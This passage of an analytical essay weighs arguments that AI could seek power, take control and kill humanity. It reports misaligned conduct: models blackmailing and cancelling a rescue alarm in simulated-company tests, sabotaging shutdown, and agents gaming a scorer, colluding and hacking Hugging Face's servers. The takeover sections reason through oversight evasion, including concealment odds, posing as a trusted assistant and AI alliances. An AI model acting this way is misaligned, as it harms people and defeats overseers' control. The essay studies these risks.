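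Finally, an agent can keep its own options open without taking anyone else's away. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others, and say they do not yet formally understand when seeking power leads to disempowering others. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow, whose work Thorstad summarises, argues that disempowering people could reduce an agent's options, for instance by leaving it with fewer agents to deal with.

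### From useful power to total control

Thorstad separates three claims that writers on AI often treat as one: that power is useful for many goals, that many intelligent agents will therefore pursue some power, and that they will pursue so much that humanity permanently loses control. He uses himself as an example. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Most people accept the first two claims about human beings, but hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Thorstad thinks existing arguments for AI takeover, including the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's well-known version, depend on the third claim and do not establish it.

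Some simple arithmetic helps to locate the disagreement. Suppose a system can achieve a share c of its goal by cooperating with people, all of it by taking control, and none of it if it tries and fails. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds. Let m be the weight the system gives to the harm an attempt would do to people, measured on the same scale. Then, judged by its own goals, the system should try only if

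p − m > c

If people already let the system achieve 95% of what it wants (c = 0.95), and it gives no weight to harming them (m = 0), it needs a better than 95% chance of success to have reason to seize power. If its goal could use any amount of resources and people allow it very little, c might be 0.01, and a 2% chance would be enough. If m is at least 1 − c, it has no reason to seize power even if success is certain.

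Instrumental convergence implies only that c is less than 1, meaning that control is worth something. Thorstad in effect expects m to be large for systems that have learned a great deal about human morality. Yudkowsky and Soares expect both c and m to be close to zero. A system with a small m might still care a little about people, which could affect how it treated them after taking control.

Only p clearly changes as AI improves. A system could cooperate for years and then stop, without any change in its goals, because an attempt had become more likely to succeed. The good behaviour of weak systems is therefore less reassuring than it looks. The danger does not require the "wide range" of agents in Thorstad's third claim, because one sufficiently powerful system with a low m could be enough, unless people or other systems stopped it.

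All this assumes a system that compares whole plans by how well they serve a stable goal, and some philosophers doubt that AI systems will work this way. A language model first learns to imitate a huge variety of human writing, and it can take on many different characters. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023) that agents built around such models are safer than older designs, because people can give them goals in ordinary language and the models understand from context that "cure cancer" does not mean "by any means". Adam Bales, another philosopher, questions whether advanced AI would maximise anything in the strict sense economists use.

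Those who worry about power-seeking can reply that a system could seek power without being a strict maximiser, if it keeps working towards an outcome, tries another route when one is blocked, and treats people's objections as obstacles. Companies have a commercial reason to train for the first two qualities, because an agent that gives up easily is not very useful. Researchers can test whether this training also produces the third.

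### Tests in simulated companies

The best-known tests come from *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), in which Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere gave 16 models from several developers control of email accounts at fictional companies. Each model had a harmless business goal. In the main scenario, the model learned from company email that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace it that afternoon with a system that had a different goal. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

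In a more extreme scenario, the same executive was trapped in a server room where the heat and lack of oxygen would kill him. An automatic alarm had gone to the emergency services, and the model could cancel it. Most of the models cancelled it at least some of the time. Telling the models not to endanger human safety or use personal matters as leverage reduced harmful behaviour in the tests but did not eliminate it.

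The models often wrote out their reasons before acting. They typically noted that blackmail was unethical and then argued that it was the best way to avoid replacement or protect the goal. This fits the third and fourth steps of the argument well, because the models treated a person who was about to interfere with their goal as an obstacle. It is weaker evidence for the first two steps, because the researchers had supplied the goal.

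The scenarios were also highly artificial. Lynch and colleagues had ruled out most of the harmless options and made the affair obvious, and they knew of no such behaviour in real use. In one version, they asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. It resorted to blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was a test. Models may therefore behave better in tests than in real use. But the model's own conclusion determined which group each run fell into, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

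Later studies suggest the behaviour depends heavily on the details of the scenario. In *Adapting Insider Risk Mitigations for Agentic Misalignment*, Francesca Gomez (2025) ran the blackmail scenario with ten models and gave them a way to raise concerns that guaranteed a pause and an independent review. The average blackmail rate fell from about 39% to about 1%. A system determined to avoid replacement by any means would presumably not accept a review so readily, so the result is evidence against a strong drive for self-preservation in these models.

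Results from shutdown tests are just as sensitive to wording. In 2025 the research group Palisade reported that OpenAI's model o3 had sabotaged a shutdown to finish a set of maths problems in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when its instructions told it to allow the shutdown. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind, repeated the test and found that the resistance disappeared when the instructions made clear that the shutdown took priority over the maths. They concluded that the resistance came more from confusion about what people wanted than from a drive to survive. Palisade's later tests still found that some models interfered despite explicit instructions, so confusion may not be the whole explanation.

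Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 described much better behaviour in tests of this kind, but the model's outputs often included remarks that it seemed to be in a test. When researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising a test, some kinds of bad behaviour became more common. So the improvement was probably real, but hard to measure.

None of these tests offered a model anything close to control over a country. A model that lets one fictional man die to protect its goal has a low m in that situation. This is relevant to whether an AI might seek power, but it isn't evidence that the AI could kill everyone or would gain anything by doing so.

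### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, when some of them broke into the real servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. They had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and written reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their findings.

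Each agent had to break into a piece of software through one particular weakness. This was impossible for an estimated 30 to 40% of the programs, which the test's creators had not intended. Agents with impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a shared place to leave messages, and within hours they had worked out how to produce the answers without doing the tasks. But they believed an automatic scorer would check how they had got the answers, so hundreds of agents began working out how the scorer worked and how to deceive it. That effort led to the attack on Hugging Face, in which about 700 agents took part.

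METR had an AI system classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
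| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

For about 60 of the 100, understanding the scorer seemed to be the main motive. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, made these classifications, and METR did not have time to check them closely. Still, Greenblatt (2026), who was one of the investigators, also gives learning about the scorer as the most common reason in his own summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

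Hundreds of agents broke into another company's computers because they expected a check that OpenAI had not set up. They could have passed by handing in the answers they already had.

The incident supports the second step of the argument because the instructions told the agents to use only the intended weakness, but many of them worked towards a passing score instead. It also supports the third step, as a small-scale example of instrumental convergence in which the final goal was a test score. Two-thirds of the agents in the sample were interested in infrastructure or credentials, and METR found that many had no clear plan for how the attack would help and were looking broadly for something useful.

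It also weakens the suggestion that moral understanding will keep language models in check. METR found no agent that thought the attack was a legitimate part of its task, and many recognised that it was out of scope. One wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back. One refused to join, and another dropped its proposal to email a researcher for access to data after a fellow agent objected that this would be manipulation. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did. In the earlier inequality, m was above zero for some of these agents, but usually far too small to stop them.

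Other findings fit the theory less well. Agents that had little left to gain often volunteered for experiments that could end their own runs, if the results might help the others. Omohundro's argument allows for this, because a planner that values survival only as a means will give it up when something else serves its goal better. But many agents also helped others whose success did nothing for their own tasks, and METR saw hardly any attempts to benefit from the group without contributing. A purely self-interested maximiser would have behaved differently. One researcher told METR that the agents' training had sometimes included working together, so the altruism may be partly a learned habit. Some agents may also have treated messages from others as instructions.

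METR identified about 95% of the agents as copies of an internal OpenAI research model that the company did not intend to release. The rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block hacking for these tests. As far as METR could tell, nobody had built the internal model to misbehave. According to OpenAI, agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May.

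In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called the incident "a major warning shot". A reader of that post suggested that the system was simply trying very hard to complete its task, and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator had become useful for that. This explanation is less alarming than a wish for power, but it is almost exactly what Omohundro and Bostrom predicted.

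The agents showed no sign of trying to rule anyone. METR found only rare and weak signs that they meant to deceive human beings rather than automatic checks, and at least one leading agent seems to have lost interest in Hugging Face once it found nothing there that would help with the test. Their goal was small, and a passing grade would have satisfied it. The investigation did not cover how training produced this behaviour, or whether the agents would have done something much worse in other circumstances. Those two unknowns matter most for the risk of mass death, because an agent with a larger goal, or one that a passing grade would not satisfy, would have had more reason to keep going.

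## How an AI could take control

An AI system that sought control over people would start with no property, legal rights or body, and would run on computers owned by someone else. Sienicki and Sienicki list six conditions for an AI to cause a catastrophe by acting on its own: capability, autonomy, access, persistence, strategic competence and weak safeguards. A system could meet all six without causing a catastrophe, and people can do great harm by misusing an AI that has little autonomy.

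### What an AI would need

People already give AI agents much of the access they would need to take control. Companies connect agents to their code and email because the agents would be of little use without it. In September 2026, after a research model had used a configuration error to reach the internet, OpenAI tested whether agents could get further than their owners intend. It told teams of agents to break out of its research environments. They found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI found no route that agents could easily exploit while also hiding from its monitors. But The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, in a separate review,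 found a flaw that would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI says it has since fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards. Because the agents were following instructions when they broke out, the exercise is evidence of their ability but not of their motives.

An AI could earn or steal money and use it to rent computers or hire freelancers, which anyone with a working account can do without meeting anyone in person. It would need human helpers for most physical work until robots could do it. People might help for pay, out of conviction, because the AI had deceived them, or because following its instructions had become their job.

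A human coup needs officers, any of whom may talk, and leaks like this have ruined many conspiracies. An AI working with copies of itself could avoid this problem, because copies of a single model come from the same training and may well share a goal. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which 300,000 copies of one model think about 50 times as fast as people, which equals 15 million researchers in raw working time. But shared training does not guarantee unity. A few agents held back from the attack on Hugging Face, though none warned a human.

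Concealment gets harder as a plot grows. Suppose each hidden act has a one-in-a-thousand chance of exposure, independently of the others. The chance that at least one has been exposed is 63% after 1,000 acts and over 99% after 5,000. A large group of AI copies would commit 5,000 acts quickly. So an AI would do better to act as a trusted assistant while that brought it more authority, and to break rules only when it was almost certain to get away with it. Its plot could also continue after exposure if the people who found out did nothing.

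### One dominant system or many

Finally, an AI would need a lead over defenders who also have AI. Whether that lead amounts to a decisive strategic advantage depends on everyone else's strength as well as the leader's. From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, but it had few of them and did not come to rule the world. An actor that used a decisive strategic advantage could set up what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with one decision-maker at the top that can prevent any threat to its position. A singleton could in principle be a democracy, so we cannot infer from the term how its subjects would live.

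In *AI 2027*, the leading American company is two months ahead of its Chinese rival when AI is making its research 25 times as fast, so its lead is worth about four years of ordinary research. Whether that would be decisive depends on the field. It might be enough to get into most of a rival's computer networks, but building a stronger army would also require factories.

The scenario put other American developers three to nine months behind the leader, but AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates the real gap at zero to two months. The same organisation, which Kokotajlo founded, has since written *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a scenario in which two rivals trail the leading company by only a month.

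Competition among AIs of similar strength would help people if some of them defended people, or at least exposed the other AIs. Kokotajlo doubts there would be enough different systems to reassure anyone. In an interview with Rodriguez, he imagined one to five companies, each running a million copies of its one to three smartest AIs, and concluded that about ten minds would decide almost everything.

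Those minds could also work together. In the earlier inequality, p − m > c, an alliance raises p, the chance of success. Two systems that give no weight to harm might each have a 30% chance of success alone and a 90% chance together, but they would have to split the prize. If they split it equally, the alliance is worth 0.45 of the prize to each, compared with 0.30 for acting alone. People could break up the alliance by offering either system more than 0.45 to inform on the other. That system would have to believe that people would keep their promise, but the alliance also requires the two systems to trust each other.

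### Handing over authority: the race ending of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* has two endings. In the "race" ending, people voluntarily give an AI power one step at a time. The American company in the scenario is OpenBrain, and its successive models are called Agent-1 to Agent-5.

| Date in the story | What happens | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| September 2027 | Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human, secretly sabotages work on controlling AI. Researchers find suspicious signs but no proof. | Training has given the system aims of its own, and tests cannot settle whether it has them. |
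| October 2027 | A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. | Fear of a rival outweighs an ambiguous warning. |
| November 2027 | Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to protect Agent-4's interests. | An AI can control its successor although people could not control the AI. |
| December 2027 to 2028 | Agent-5 advises most senior officials, then gains a free hand in the economy and the armed forces. | Officials rely on one system, and the older AIs that monitor it fail or collude. |
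| 2028 to 2029 | The American and Chinese AIs urge their own sides to arm, then propose a peace in which a jointly designed AI replaces them both. It secretly serves the two AIs. | Rival AIs can make a bargain that both trust, and neither exposes the other. |
| 2030 | The joint AI, which now has a robot economy, kills almost everyone. | It no longer needs people and cares almost nothing for them. |

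Even if each of the six assumptions had an 80% chance given the ones before it, the whole scenario would have only a 26% chance. Other routes could also lead to a takeover, so this figure is not an estimate of the overall risk.

Agent-5 lobbies, trades favours and gives excellent advice. Kokotajlo and colleagues think their story would still make sense if Agent-5 were no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist. This makes the scenario more believable than one in which a superintelligence can talk anyone into anything. It also means people have several chances to say no. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain finds out that Agent-4 is misaligned and shuts it down, and humans stay in control.

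The third assumption seems the most doubtful. Agent-4 has to work out how to give a more capable system a chosen goal, a problem its makers failed to solve. In the scenario, it succeeds because it has hundreds of thousands of very fast researchers. But those researchers were supposed to be working on the same problem for OpenBrain, so the scenario also assumes that people can't tell honest work from sabotage.

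In AI 2027, people lose control of their future well before the AI kills them. The scenario gives December 2027 as probably the last month in which they had a plausible chance of keeping control. Agent-5 might have managed a coup by then, but it waited because people could probably still have switched it off. For the next two and a half years, most people live comfortably but without power, with cures for most diseases and a luxurious basic income. By 2030 nobody is in a position to resist, so the killing that year needs an explanation separate from the takeover.

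### Dependence after a disaster: the story in Yudkowsky and Soares's book

Yudkowsky and Soares reverse the order, so that mass death comes first and helps the AI gain control. In their story, a company called Galvanic sets a new AI called Sable to work on famous mathematical problems. Sable works out that it could achieve more without human control and hides this. Businesses start using it, its copies cooperate, and one escapes to computers Galvanic does not control. It acquires money and human helpers, some of whom do not know who they are working for.

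At this stage Sable still needs people, because they run the power stations and make the chips. It causes a pandemic that kills many people and leaves many survivors ill. The survivors turn to AI to find treatments and to AI-controlled robots to replace missing workers, so they give AI more and more computing power and machinery. Sable eventually becomes far more intelligent and no longer needs people, and humanity dies out.

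The story assumes that a system could form such a plan without its developers noticing, that its copies would stick to the plan, and that the escaped copy would find enough computing power without anyone tracing it. It also assumes that no rival AI would expose Sable, and that nobody would link the pandemic to AI until it was too late. Making the survivors dependent on AI would be hard. The disaster has to hurt people enough that they need AI for nearly everything, but the electricity grid and the chip factories must keep running even though the people who run them are sick. If the AI misjudged this, it could destroy its own supply of electricity and chips.

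Yudkowsky and Soares argue that anyone can predict that a much better chess player will win without being able to predict the moves, so they do not offer Sable as a forecast. The comparison works only if both sides start with similar pieces. A competent amateur will beat the world champion if the champion starts with few enough pieces, and an AI running on somebody else's computers starts with very few resources.

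### How *AI 2027* has held up

The AI Futures Project first graded the scenario in February 2026 and found that progress on its quantitative measures was about 65% of the predicted pace. OpenAI's revenue had grown slightly faster than predicted, while scores on a well-known programming test had risen much more slowly. In July, the graders, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), revised the figure to about 75%. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) gave a range of 70 to 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They also recorded a clear miss on the prediction that China's government would merge the country's AI projects in mid-2026, because they thought they would have heard by now if that had happened.

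On 5 November, METR reported on 11 weeks of research inside Anthropic. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), the main finding was that AI development was moving very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone had made progress about 1.7 times as fast, a speedup that came five months earlier than in *AI 2027*. Less than three months before, their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of that much acceleration by November at under 4%. They all now expect an AI in 2027 that could replace a company's entire human research staff, unless developers deliberately slow down.

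METR would not have been surprised by a true figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3. The estimate rests on well-specified tests, and outsiders cannot check it because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but the bottleneck analysis is redacted.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google point the other way. From June to October, the length of the real research tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* had projected. Both findings could be right if AI mainly speeds up research that computers can check. Progress would then still be faster than the evidence up to October suggested, but slower than the scenario requires.

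The grades also cover only capability, computing and money, which leaves out most of the table above. A good score is not evidence that officials would trust an Agent-5 or that two AIs would strike a secret bargain.

### Why people might grant the access

The committee in *AI 2027* keeps using a suspect system because a competitor is close behind. Suppose two developers each run an independent 10% risk of losing control of their AI. The chance that at least one loses control is 19%. If one developer stops, the chance falls to 10%. That is a large gain for the world, but only the developer that stopped loses customers and influence. If both systems share the same flaw, one developer's pause may not reduce the risk at all. States face a similar choice. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes how the American government draws AI companies closer once it sees that AI could give a decisive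 strategic advantage in cyberwarfare. An army that checks each of its AI's decisions by hand will also be slower than one that does not.

Anthropic's behaviour in February 2026 fits this account. The company dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor and Transformer, it would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

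Events later in the year fit less well. On 18 August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Part of that training stopped for two weeks. On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training for several weeks. On 12 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* for outside evaluators inside AI companies and for coordination on the speed of progress. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Later that month OpenAI paused training again. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had also shelved the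 October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

So a leading company can stop, even with rivals a month or two behind. But OpenAI's second pause lasted only 11 days, and the company resumed training on 1 October after fixing the flaws it had found and cutting off internet access. Each pause also followed an indisputable incident, while the fictional committee would have had to stop for much longer based only on hints.

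By November the warnings had become more urgent. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Paul Christiano, a researcher on OpenAI's board, thought an AI takeover was possible within 6 to 12 months and wanted a pause until security and alignment were much better. Christiano was speaking for himself, and Mother Jones describes predictions of a disaster that soon as outliers even among people who fear one. Lifland and colleagues wanted an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. Zvi still considered such collective action possible but not under way. *2027*, a post on the personal blog The Random Archivist, claims that OpenAI published safety documentation for a newer Astra model on 17 November and rated the model High for self-improvement. This is weak evidence, but if the claim is right, shelving GPT-6.1 Astra delayed the series by only weeks.

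### Does intelligence give power?

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR quoted in Mother Jones, expects that AI systems emerging from an intelligence explosion could "very easily overpower human civilization in a conflict". Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, thinks such predictions confuse intelligence with power. In CNA's *How would AI kill all humans?*, he argues that the AI in Bostrom's example, which turns the planet into paperclips, would need planning permission for its factories. Interest groups would go to court, and environmental activists would stand in front of the bulldozers. Walsh points out that people are already resisting data centres in this way.

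He is right that being clever does not get a factory built. But such objections work best against an actor that operates openly and needs consent, and both takeover stories get around them. Sable hides, while in *AI 2027* governments waive the rules in special economic zones because they want weapons and growth. By the time the joint AI asks for more land, it has captured the institutions that could refuse. Courts and permits protect people only as long as officials enforce them. They do reliably cause delay, which is useful if someone uses the time to look for faults.

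Physical production is slow as well. By the end of 2028 in the story, the zones build a million robots a month. If output then doubled every year, they would have built about 32 million more by mid-2030, roughly one for every 250 people. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect somewhat faster growth, partly because a car factory already makes its own weight in cars in less than a year. Even so, the AI wins because people have stopped trying to limit it, not because of the number of robots.

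In the best-known reply to the sceptics, the 2020 essay *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, Kokotajlo used history to argue that a small force can sometimes conquer a large part of the world with only a modest advantage in technology and cunning. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro and 168 men captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa, who had an army of tens of thousands nearby. Both invaders knew little about the places they were invading, and the Spaniards fought among themselves.

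These conquests are good evidence that a side with fewer people and less land can win, but much weaker evidence that an AI would. Cortés took the capital with tens of thousands of local allies, especially from Tlaxcala, who had their own reasons for fighting the Aztecs. Smallpox had already killed a large part of the city's population. Pizarro arrived just as a civil war was ending. Kokotajlo also chose cases in which the invaders won. Other invasions failed, such as Pánfilo de Narváez's 1528 expedition into Florida, which only four of about 300 men survived.

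The allies may be the most useful part of the comparison, since they suggest that an AI would look for people who already had an enemy and offer to help. But people facing an AI would probably have AIs of their own, whereas the Aztecs had no Spanish weapons or advisers. People would also have built the AI, studied it for years and supplied its electricity. In 1520 the Aztecs drove Cortés out of their capital and killed hundreds of his men, but he recovered because he could retreat to Tlaxcala. An AI that failed at its first attempt would also need a refuge, with electricity and chips that its opponents could not cut off.

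## Whether an AI could kill everyone

Killing 8.3 billion people is a physical task, and an AI with a reason to do it might still fail. Whether an AI could kill everyone is therefore a separate question from whether it would have a reason to.

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, considers only whether an AI could kill everyone. It starts from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely scattered. Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the researchers were asking whether every human being would die, not just whether society would collapse. One convincing scenario would refute their hypothesis, but failing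 to find one would not prove it, since a scenario they had not thought of might still work.

### Three hazards

The team found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Nine countries together own more than 12,000 warheads. Even if an AI launched them all, Vermeer thinks the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter (a long cold period caused by smoke blocking sunlight) would most likely leave survivors. There are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. But a smaller amount of ash could still be enough to kill everyone.

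Walsh thinks today's stockpiles could perhaps kill half of humanity, mainly through famine (*How would AI actually kill all humans?*, Information Age). That would be five times the threshold for mass death, but not extinction, because about four billion people would survive.

An AI would also need a way to get the weapons launched. According to the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk*, the RAND team thought strict safeguards ruled this out "at present", but thought this could change if governments used AI in their nuclear decisions or an AI gained unauthorised access. Governments say nuclear controls are not connected to the internet, but Walsh points out that the Stuxnet computer worm still reached Iran's nuclear centrifuges in 2010, apparently on a USB stick.

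Vermeer and his colleagues could not determine whether disease was a likely route to extinction, but they could not rule it out. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. A disease would have to spare fewer than one person in two million to leave fewer than 4,000 alive.

The 800,000 would be spread thinly if chance alone decided who lived. A city of a million would have about 100 survivors, and a town of 10,000 would have one. But the calculation assumes that the disease reaches everyone. In a real pandemic, some communities would cut themselves off, and the RAND team saw this as the main obstacle to killing everyone. They thought that deliberate design could probably bring lethality close to 100% and that an AI could make the disease spread quickly around the world. The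 AI would still have to find and kill the people who had isolated themselves.

Walsh is more sceptical. He argues that viruses that spread easily tend to be less deadly, because a very deadly one kills its hosts before they can pass it on. Covid-19 killed less than 1% of humanity, while the Black Death killed more than a third of Europe. This is good evidence about the diseases likely to arise naturally, but weaker evidence about a designed disease, which need not have evolved under the same pressures.

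Extreme engineered warming, the third hazard, came closest to refuting the hypothesis. The team thought people could survive ordinary climate change by moving as far as the poles if necessary, but concluded that warming this extreme could in principle leave no habitable refuge. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the team calling this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis". They were unsure what AI would contribute, since people could do the same thing without it. Whoever tried would have to hide a very large industrial effort from international monitoring. Warming is also slower than a pandemic, so others would have more time to find the source and stop it.

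So the study is less reassuring than its starting hypothesis. One hazard would probably leave survivors, one might not, and one could leave nowhere to live. Vermeer and his colleagues did not think any of the three could cause extinction by accident, and even an actor who intended it would face severe obstacles. But such an actor could combine hazards, so that one killed people another had missed. A small group of survivors would also be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the academic literature, notes that some past natural cataclysms might have wiped out humans if they had happened in our time.

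### The dispute over biology

In September 2026, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and warned that AI could kill everyone. For *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Brown (2026) then asked people on both sides of the debate how software could do that.

Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, said that many people already ask AI systems which laboratory experiments to run. He could easily imagine a much smarter AI tricking one of these people into making and releasing a deadly virus. Soares suggested that an AI might not need to trick anyone if it could use an automated laboratory.

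Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University who also has a doctorate in microbiology, replied that a design is a long way from a working virus. He compared the work to building a Lego model without instructions, where one misplaced piece makes the whole thing collapse. If biology were as easy as Larsen and Soares suppose, he said, designing drugs would be easy too. He also credited laws, policing and control of supply chains with keeping chemical weapons rare even though their blueprints are openly available.

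Xing's first point counts most against an AI that gets only one attempt. An AI could try again after a failure, as laboratories do, but each attempt would take time, materials and probably human staff, and would give people another chance to notice. His second point is weaker. Chemical attacks may be rare partly because few people have had both the skill and the wish to carry one out, and an AI with both would be a new kind of opponent. Chemical weapons also do not spread from person to person.

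Even if Larsen is right about the laboratory, his scenario also leaves a gap between mass death and extinction. Tricking one scientist might be enough to start a pandemic, but it would do nothing about the communities that isolate themselves afterwards.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objected to the form of the argument. She said that scientific claims must be falsifiable, meaning that some possible evidence could prove them wrong, and that claims that aren't falsifiable resemble religious arguments. Soares considers the details beside the point, for the reason he and Yudkowsky gave in their chess comparison. He said the AI he fears could "start from almost nothing" and end up with its own nuclear weapons or something more advanced. Xing called such appeals "handwaving" and said that laws and regulations need a chain of physical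 evidence with measurable consequences.

Khlaaf is right that no experiment could refute the claim that a superintelligence would find some way to kill everyone. The claim could still be true, but it gives a doubter no reason to change their mind. The separate steps it would need are easier to test. Researchers can measure whether AI helps people complete difficult laboratory work, and whether robots can keep a factory running without staff. Xing's practical objections would be much weaker if the answer to both were yes. If the answer to both stayed no as AI improved, Larsen and Soares would have to explain why.

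### Carrying on without people

Vermeer and his colleagues concluded that an AI trying to cause extinction would fail unless it had all four of the following:

1. the aim of causing human extinction
2. control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or factories
3. the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection for long enough
4. the ability to survive and keep operating without people to maintain it.

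An AI that met only the first three requirements might be able to cause mass death, but without the fourth it would probably destroy itself before it could kill everyone. As people died or stayed at home, power stations would stop and the data centres running the AI would lose power. Some communities would survive this first disaster, perhaps including fishing villages that had never used a data centre. Extinction would require further action against the survivors, so the AI would have to keep working after the people who ran its power supply were gone.

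AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, describes murdering all humans in a society like ours as suicide for the AI. An AI that needs people to keep it running, and wants to keep working towards a goal, has a strong reason to keep them alive for now. This need protects people less from an AI that can reach its goal before the power fails.

It is uncertain how long the protection will last. Ajeya Cotra has proposed a milestone called self-sufficient AI, which she describes in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* as AI systems with enough mines, factories, chip plants and robots to keep increasing their own numbers without human labour, physical or mental. If a plague killed everyone, these systems would repair what broke and carry on. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) considered such systems plausible within 5 to 10 years. Machines would have to do an enormous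 range of jobs, from repairing power lines to making parts for chipmaking equipment.

An AI could kill everyone without all of this, however, as long as it outlasted the last people. Suppose it had its own electricity but could not make new chips, and a tenth of its remaining computers failed each year. More than half would still be working after six years. That might be long enough to kill the survivors, although the AI would eventually stop working too. RAND's fourth requirement is therefore easier to meet than Cotra's milestone, but an AI that valued its own future would have reason to wait until it reached Cotra's milestone.

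Robots could shorten the wait. In a separate paper, researchers at RAND warn that a software update might be enough to make millions of robots serve an AI adversary. But the AI would first have to gain control of the robots, and a robot that can carry boxes or patrol a street cannot necessarily repair a chip plant. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports the 2026 International AI Safety Report's conclusion that present systems cannot make humanity lose control.

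### An AI that is already in control

The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that works on threats to humanity's survival, published a critical reply to the RAND study. It objected that the researchers had picked three hazards and assumed that a far more intelligent opponent would keep to them. It also argued that they had skipped the most important step, which is the AI taking control. The reply said an AI could do this without killing many people, then cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

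The reply's example is the Netherlands in 1940. The country had 9 million people, and it surrendered after Germany bombed Rotterdam and killed about 1,150 of them, or about 0.01% of the population.

The example shows that conquest can require far fewer deaths than extinction, but not that it usually will. The Soviet Union lost about 27 million people in the same war, around a seventh of its population, and did not surrender. The Dutch also had reason to think most of them would live if they surrendered. People who expected an AI to kill them all would have much less reason to stop fighting, so the AI would have to hide its intentions.

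The point about time is stronger. An AI trying to kill everyone while people can still fight back has to act quickly, because any survivors might switch it off. An AI that already controls the armed forces and the electricity supply has no deadline. It could build a self-sufficient economy before it harmed anyone, and it could take its time searching for isolated communities. It could even cause extinction without mass death, by keeping births low enough for the population to halve every generation. A population of 8.3 billion would then fall to one person in about 33 generations, or roughly a thousand years.

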